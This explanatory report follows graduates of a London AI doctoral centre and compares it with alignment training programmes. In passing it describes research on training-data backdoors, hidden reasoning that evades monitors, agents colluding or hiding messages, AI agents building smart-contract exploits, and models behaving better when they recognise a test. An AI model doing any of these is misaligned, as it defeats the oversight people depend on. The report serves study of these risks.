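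In 2026 Safe Intelligence opened early access to Spec27, a product for AI applications and agents. Customers define how their system should behave, and the software generates tests of the system's robustness and security and monitors it in use. Spec27 needs no privileged access to the model or its code, so it can check a chatbot that belongs to another company, but it can't prove anything about the network's arithmetic.

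Benedikt Brückner, who now also has a doctorate, has continued to work on verification. SAIL's page *Dr Benedikt Brückner* lists a 2025 paper written with Henriksen and Lomuscio, and 2026 papers on object detectors and on models that control robots from images and instructions.

### Jorgensen's route into public policy

Jorgensen went from simulating the effects of lending models to examining systems that public bodies use.

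During the PhD, Jorgensen interned for six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. One project there was about how organisations could collect demographic data to detect bias. A bank can't easily compare its treatment of ethnic groups if it doesn't know its customers' ethnicity, but asking for it raises problems of privacy and trust. A second project concerned which methods of reducing bias are legal under UK and EU law. Jorgensen joined discussions with barristers and with British and US officials, and had to learn to write for policymakers.

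Mackenzie Jorgensen planned to use the legal work in her thesis and then find a postdoctoral job that combined AI, ethics and policy (STAI CDT, *Mackenzie Jorgensen on her internship*, 2023). The legal work became part of the thesis, and she found such a job at the Alan Turing Institute, which she joined to work on the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network (STAI CDT, 2025).

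The job at the institute concerned human oversight and whether methods that respond to an AI system's uncertainty are legal. Suppose a benefits office automatically approves claims when its model is confident and sends the rest to a caseworker. If the model is uncertain about 5 per cent of claims from one ethnic group and 20 per cent from another, people in the second group are four times as likely to wait for a caseworker. Even if the office added the caseworker to protect them, it would still need to justify the delays.

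Northumbria University now lists Jorgensen's research, including a September 2025 submission to a call for evidence on human rights and AI regulation, and a report on a workshop about evaluating language models for policing. Another paper, from February 2026, uses an unsupervised bias detection tool to audit a risk-profiling algorithm from the Dutch public sector. Such a tool looks for groups of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently, without needing to know their race or sex. It can therefore help when those data are missing, a problem Jorgensen worked on as an intern, though an auditor must still find out who is in each group and whether the difference is justified.

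### Who went into AI safety?

Ward is now research director of Arrow, a new non-profit in London, according to MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*. Ward's interests include training models with deliberate flaws to study them, and measuring how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. This measurement matters because people who monitor AI systems often rely on the written reasoning. Ward's earlier employers include the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, and the non-profits LawZero and Redwood Research. The order of those jobs is unclear, and some may have come before the end of the PhD.

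Five other people from the centre have known jobs connected with AI safety but no confirmed thesis title. Matt MacDermott was a research scientist at LawZero before joining Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Matt MacDermott* gives the job as associate programme officer for technical AI safety. FMAI Lab's *Current members* lists "Model checking agents that learn" beside MacDermott's name, but this may be the title of the original project rather than the thesis.

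Nandi Schoots is a postdoctoral researcher in Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to the institute's page on Schoots, the research covers controlling models before and during training, and preventing agents from colluding or hiding messages in their output.

Richard Willis was due to start a postdoctoral project in June 2025 on how AI assistants handle conflicts between their users and everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute funded it as one of 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI. Willis gives the example of an assistant that books a doctor's appointment and could take the earliest slot or leave it for someone more ill. If every assistant takes the earliest slot, a patient with a minor complaint may be seen today while an urgent case waits a week. The project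 aimed to produce tests that developers could run on their own models (STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025)). Willis's doctoral work had assumed that agents calculate what is best for themselves, while the new tests would examine how assistants built on language models actually behave. Willis welcomed the change because the PhD had felt rather far from practical use.

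Anna Gausen had moved to the AI Security Institute by December 2025. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes her team's experiments with nearly 100,000 people. About 77,000 took part in a study of persuasion, and 16,000 played games in which an AI tried to get secret information out of them. Another 3,500 talked to AI systems over a month, and some came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less. Gausen's research as a student was on a related subject, misinformation and social media algorithms, but on a smaller scale.

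Lennart Wachowiak has moved from working on robots that explain themselves to working on AI advisers that warn people when another AI is manipulating them. In *Lennart Wachowiak*, Wachowiak lists a 2026 fellowship in technical AI safety at ERA:AI in Cambridge, followed by a postdoctoral position at Oxford.

The centre gave Ward and Schoots several years to do research, but both had already chosen their field, so it is only partly responsible for their careers. Ward started working on the risks of advanced AI in 2019, a year before joining. Schoots was one of the main organisers of the first AI Safety Camp, according to MATS's *Nandi Schoots*, and that camp took place before the centre admitted anyone.

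### Placements and fellowships

Jorgensen's internship is the clearest case of a placement shaping a career, because Jorgensen described its influence at the time and later found the kind of job it had led them to consider. Jorgensen advised other students to do an internship in their second year, early enough to apply what they learn to their thesis.

Gausen's route is harder to interpret because several experiences could have helped. During the year of the Turing enrichment placement, Gausen co-wrote a report on generative AI and national security for a centre at the Turing, drawing on interviews with more than 50 experts from government, universities and elsewhere (STAI CDT's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024)). That was good preparation for a government institute, but Gausen had also studied disinformation at the company Logically AI and harms to workers at Microsoft Research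 (STAI CDT's *Anna Gausen*).

The Talos Fellowship is meant to start or speed up careers in European policy. Israel Mason-Williams, an affiliated student, joined its spring 2025 group, according to STAI CDT. Mason-Williams was still working on a PhD, so it is too early to judge the fellowship's effect. Luke Thorburn has combined the PhD with a research fellowship at the AI & Democracy Foundation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Luke Thorburn*, and has worked with Ofcom on evaluating recommendation algorithms.

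Other students stayed in universities after their placements. Russo worked part-time with the accountancy firm Ernst & Young from January to April 2021 on detecting "back doors" in language models, which an attacker creates by planting examples in the training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The dates and the centre's involvement suggest this was Russo's first-year group project. Kopecka spent autumn 2023 at the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna, studying whether a robot's appearance affects the explanations people want from it. Wachowiak worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team in 2024–25 and then chose academic research.

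Students who apply for a policy placement probably already want a policy career. To measure the placement's effect, the centre would have to compare students who got one with similar applicants who were turned down, and it may not have had enough students in either group.

### The missing graduates

The table can't show what share of students finish, how long they usually take or which sector employs most of them. At least 32 students joined in the first three years. Jobs are known for eleven people, including only three of the eleven students listed in the 2019 cohort, which has had the longest to finish. Aamal Hussain, from the same cohort, completed a thesis in 2024, but no later job is confirmed.

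Of those eleven people, only Henriksen is known to have gone from the PhD to a company. Even if all eleven belong to the first three cohorts, another 21 students are unaccounted for, so industry's share could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if none of them went into it, to 69 per cent, if all of them did. The true share is probably well above one in eleven, because university researchers usually have public profiles, while people building models for a bank may not.

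The completion dates have a similar bias, because a list of graduates leaves out anyone who gave up or is still writing. STAI CDT's *Dylan Cope presents paper at ALIFE 2024* (2024) still described Cope as a student five years after the first cohort started. Among the graduates, Henriksen took just over four years, Russo about four years and four months, and Jorgensen four years and nine months, although the internship may have added to that. Funding normally lasts four years, so each probably ran past it.

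The University of Edinburgh's centre in biomedical AI also recruited from 2019 to 2023, but its alumni destinations are a poor guide to where the London students went. Its alumni's employers include AstraZeneca, Novartis and the NHS, which have obvious uses for biomedical training. In autumn 2025, 42 per cent of the Edinburgh alumni were in industry, 42 per cent in academia, 11 per cent in research organisations and 5 per cent in healthcare, according to AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*.

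Edinburgh doesn't give the number of graduates behind the percentages. The smallest group that fits them is 19 people, split eight, eight, two and one. In a group that small, one person moving to another category would change a share by 5 percentage points. The shares also depend on the date, since Jorgensen would have counted under research organisations in July 2025 and under academia after moving to Northumbria. Gausen's government job and MacDermott's job at a funder don't fit any of the four categories.

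## How does the centre differ from alignment training programmes?

Alignment training programmes take weeks or months to prepare people for alignment research. Four of them, ARENA, LASR Labs, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, take people in London, so the centre's students could join one without leaving the city. All four focus far more on large language models than on logic, but they differ in how much they teach and how much research they require.

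### Four short programmes

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the closest to a taught course. Its eighth round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Participants spent one week on each of four subjects: the basics of neural networks, the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, and methods for testing language models. They spent the final week on their own projects. They wrote code in pairs, and on one day they built GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. ARENA received 571 applications and chose participants through a coding test and interviews. Of the 27 who started, 26 finished, and 12 of those had a PhD or were working towards one.

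ARENA measures learning by asking participants to rate themselves. Their average score for interpretability rose from 3.7 out of 10 to 6.4, and for testing language models from 3.7 to 7.3. Some of the gain may come from low ratings at the start, since a significant minority later thought they had underestimated themselves. The job figures are also weak evidence of the course's effect, because the six participants with full-time posts in AI safety or alignment waiting for them had all secured these before ARENA began. Six more were in the middle of applications, two of which had come about through attending ARENA.

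Many people use ARENA as a first step. ARENA says its alumni go on to programmes such as MATS and LASR Labs, and to employers such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on alignment.

At LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), participants write a research paper. Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview. The next round lasts 13 weeks from 11 January 2027. Participants spend the first week judging possible projects, then form teams of three or four and work under an experienced researcher, often from Google DeepMind, Apollo or the AI Security Institute. In 2025, three of the teams' papers appeared at the main NeurIPS conference, one of the leading conferences in machine learning. LASR Labs reports that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, some of them at OpenAI and the EU's AI Act office. Open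 Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £230,010 for the programme.

MATS is much larger, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in a cohort. Each fellow works on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. The seven tracks include experiments on AI models, theory, policy, computer security and biosecurity. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research. MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports a recent acceptance rate of roughly 80 per cent. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing and meals, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

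About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. MATS used language models to reject the weakest applications and score the rest. On the experimental research track, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical score, or only 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely an applicant's experience matched the projects they wanted. Someone with 80 out of 100 on every measure would keep that score if their experience was directly relevant but fall to 64 if it was distant. A logic specialist who wanted to switch to language models could easily have lost marks this way.

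MATS has since added reasoning tests, and assessments of coding and research judgement for the experimental track. MATS reports that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In a 2025 survey of what alumni had gained from the programme, the most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Together, these three kinds of help with getting hired were mentioned more than twice as often as skill.

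MATS acknowledges in its analysis of the survey that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The 75 per cent figure also does not show how many people would have entered the field anyway. MATS has thousands of applicants, so it could estimate this by following people who came just above and just below its cut-off.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, with funding and mentors from Anthropic. Fellows mostly use open models and public services rather than the company's internal systems. According to Anthropic, over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. Applicants need to program well in Python but don't need a PhD, publications or machine-learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's careers notice *Anthropic Fellows Program*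 (2026). The next intake has five tracks, including one on the performance of machine-learning systems and one on economics and policy, so some fellows may not work on alignment.

The centre's figures in this table are for its funded cohorts, with the stipend and allowance it expected for 2024–25:

| | The centre | ARENA | LASR Labs | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 years | 4–5 weeks | 13 weeks | 10–12 weeks, plus an optional 6–12 months | 4 months |
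| Intake | About 10 to 20 a year | 27 in summer 2026 | Not stated | About 120 per cohort | Not stated |
| Support | £21,237 a year, plus fees | Food, housing and travel | £15,000, plus food and flights | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | £2,310 a week in London |
| Research costs | At least £2,500 a year | Not stated | Not stated | Up to $16,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Main output | Thesis | Week-long project | Team paper | Research project | Paper or other public work |
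| Known funder | UKRI | Not stated | Coefficient Giving | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Published destinations | No overall figures | 6 of 26 already had posts in the field | 90% in AI safety or security | 75% in alignment, transparency or security | Over 40% of first cohort at Anthropic |

A single MATS cohort has 120 people, nearly twice as many as the 66 PhD students in the centre's five intakes. But those students do 264 person-years of research over four years, compared with about 28 for the MATS cohort over 12 weeks, before any extensions.

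### Different harms, different evidence

Most of the centre's research deals with systems that are incorrect, unfair or impossible to understand. A lending model can do harm in all three ways without having any goals. The short programmes focus more on capable models that pursue goals nobody intended. LASR Labs, for example, requires every project to address a concrete way advanced AI could threaten human survival. A model with hidden goals might give correct and fair answers until doing so conflicted with those goals, so checking its answers might not reveal the problem. Ward and MacDermott worked on such models at the centre, but most of its students did not.

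Researchers usually have to test a capable model to find out what it will do. In a project for MATS and the Anthropic fellowship, Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and four colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together developed attacks worth $4.6 million on the contracts exploited after March 2025, which was too late for the models to have learned about the original attacks in training.

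The team then gave two of the models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. According to MATS, both models found two new flaws and produced attacks worth $3,694. GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run, so an attacker using it would have made a profit of only $218. Still, this shows that an AI agent's attacks could already earn more than they cost to run.

No proof could have supplied these figures, because they depend on what the models happened to learn. The experiment showed how urgent the problem is, but it didn't make any contract safe. To fix the problem, a contract's owner could use formal verification to prove that no sequence of transactions lets anyone withdraw more than they are owed. If that rule and the model of the blockchain were right, the proof would hold against any attacker, including a much more capable AI.

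Large experiments also cost money. Anthropic's monthly computing budget for each fellow is about the same as the centre's minimum allowance for research and conferences over a whole PhD. The centre's students may also have had access to university computers, but many chose questions they could answer with mathematics or, as MacDermott did, on a laptop.

### Is four years too long?

A student who joined the centre in October 2019 had to choose a subject before GPT-3 came out and would have been finishing after GPT-4's release. Someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2031 or later, and many people in AI safety think important decisions will come before then. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. Some researchers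 and company leaders now want AI development as a whole to slow down soon.

Students can still publish during the PhD, as Ward did with the papers on deception and intention. A good definition or theorem also stays useful longer than a measurement. Ward's test of intention works on any model that accepts a prompt, and Hussain's results on when learning agents settle will still be true in 2031. The smart-contract figures describe models that newer ones have already surpassed, although other researchers can reuse the 405 contracts.

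LASR Labs says that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years, which is another argument for a longer programme. Its own participants get one week to practise this before they choose a project. In MATS's Anthropic stream, mentors pitch most of the projects, and fellows have about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. Having mentors propose projects saves time, and an experienced mentor will often choose better than a beginner. But a fellow who always works on someone else's question may not learn to find their own.

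The short programmes also leave little room for theory. ARENA's timetable has no week on logic or verification, and its participants estimated that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material it already covers. MATS offers more theory. It has a track on the mathematics and philosophy of agents, and one stream places fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley that aims to explain mathematically how neural networks behave. That stream looks for people with a strong mathematical background, so it relies on teaching they received elsewhere. With the extension, a fellow could spend more than a year on a theoretical problem, which is long enough for serious work but much shorter than a PhD.

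### Who pays, and who hires?

The short programmes rely heavily on a few organisations. Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute provide speakers for ARENA and supervisors for LASR Labs, and both have hired MATS alumni. Coefficient Giving has funded LASR Labs and employs some of its former participants. Anthropic pays its fellows, chooses their research priorities and then hires many of them. If these organisations share a mistaken view of which risks matter, the trainees may adopt it. A fellow who hopes to work at a company may also hesitate to publish criticism of it.

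This closeness has advantages. Employers know which skills they lack, and a mentor who has worked with someone for three months can judge them better than an interviewer. Some MATS alumni work at the AI Security Institute or in university research groups rather than at companies. MATS says around 10 per cent of its alumni have helped to found organisations or research teams.

The centre depended even more on one funder, as the failure of the STaR-AI bid showed. But UKRI doesn't sell AI systems, and it committed funding for long enough for each student to finish a PhD, so students had less to fear from their funder if their results embarrassed an AI company.

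### How far does testing go?

The most thorough safety arguments for frontier models, the most capable of their time, now run to dozens of pages. Anthropic published one for its own models, the *Risk Report*, in August 2026. It concludes, among other things, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. According to the report, experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training and an examination of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

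The combined strength of four such reasons depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same cause. Suppose each would miss a dangerous model three times in ten. All four would miss it less than once in a hundred times if their errors were independent, but might miss it three times in ten if they shared a weakness. One possible weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes.

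Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

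This reassurance is limited because it will no longer apply as the models improve. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research dangerously. METR had much more access than for its previous review, including extensive private data, which gave it better evidence but still required it to make a judgement. It again found that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

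Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature, because the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned during training to do well on such tests. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can examine the reasoning and, in time, agree on standards.

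Formal methods couldn't have filled the gap, because the largest network in the 2026 verification contest was far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody has a formal specification of "pursues no unintended goals". People who favour experiments can fairly argue that companies are already using these models, so imperfect evidence about them is more useful than a proof about something else.

Supporters of the centre's approach can reply that a developer doesn't need to prove anything about the model if it can prove enough about the code the model writes and enforce limits on the model's actions. Tests would still have to cover persuasion, bad advice and anything else nobody can specify.

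### The 2023 summit and the word "frontier"

The centre's members have also joined the political debate about advanced AI. After governments, companies and researchers met at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the centre gathered comments from its students, supervisors and directors, including Black, Russo, Wachowiak and Sanjay Modgil, a supervisor at King's. The comments it selected focused on regulation, safety and trust, and the need to consult people from many disciplines, particularly those often left out of such discussions. Modgil had also written about why regulating AI requires an interdisciplinary approach. These concerns were closer to the centre's work on trust and fairness than to the short programmes' work on models with unintended goals.

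Mackenzie Jorgensen co-wrote a more radical criticism, *"Frontier AI," Power, and the Public Interest*. It began as a discussion of large language models in a data ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute, according to STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen co-authors paper accepted into the Harvard Data Science Review* (2024). The paper is about who benefits from this technology and who decides, the two questions in its subtitle. It argues that society should treat AI as "a global public utility subject to democratic control", with communities helping to set its direction.

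The criticism partly applies to the short programmes. The word "frontier" suggests that AI must advance in the direction the leading companies are taking, and a fellow who tests those companies' models usually accepts that direction as given. Yet public control wouldn't solve the technical problem, because a publicly owned model could still pursue goals that no voter or engineer had intended. Solving the technical problem wouldn't be enough either, since a model that did exactly what its developer wanted could still harm the public.

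### People who have used both routes

Lennart Wachowiak is the clearest example of someone from the centre who has also taken part in an alignment training programme. Wachowiak held a fellowship at ERA:AI, which LASR Labs counts among the programmes similar to its own. Wachowiak's newer work on manipulation still draws on an earlier interest in what people need a machine to tell them.

At a conference for UKRI's AI centres in October 2025, another of the centre's students, Matt Barker, chaired a session in which Bessie O'Dell of the AI Security Institute advised PhD students on careers in AI safety and security (STAI CDT).

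Some people from other universities have joined a training programme during a doctorate, and others have done so before starting one. ARENA's summer 2026 course included eight doctoral students, and many of the academics on it wanted to move into AI safety. Johannes Treutlein joined MATS in summer 2022, then started a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024.

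Marius Hobbhahn, who did a PhD in machine learning, joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and now runs Apollo Research. Hobbhahn thinks Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust one another, and the programme let several of them see each other's research before they committed.
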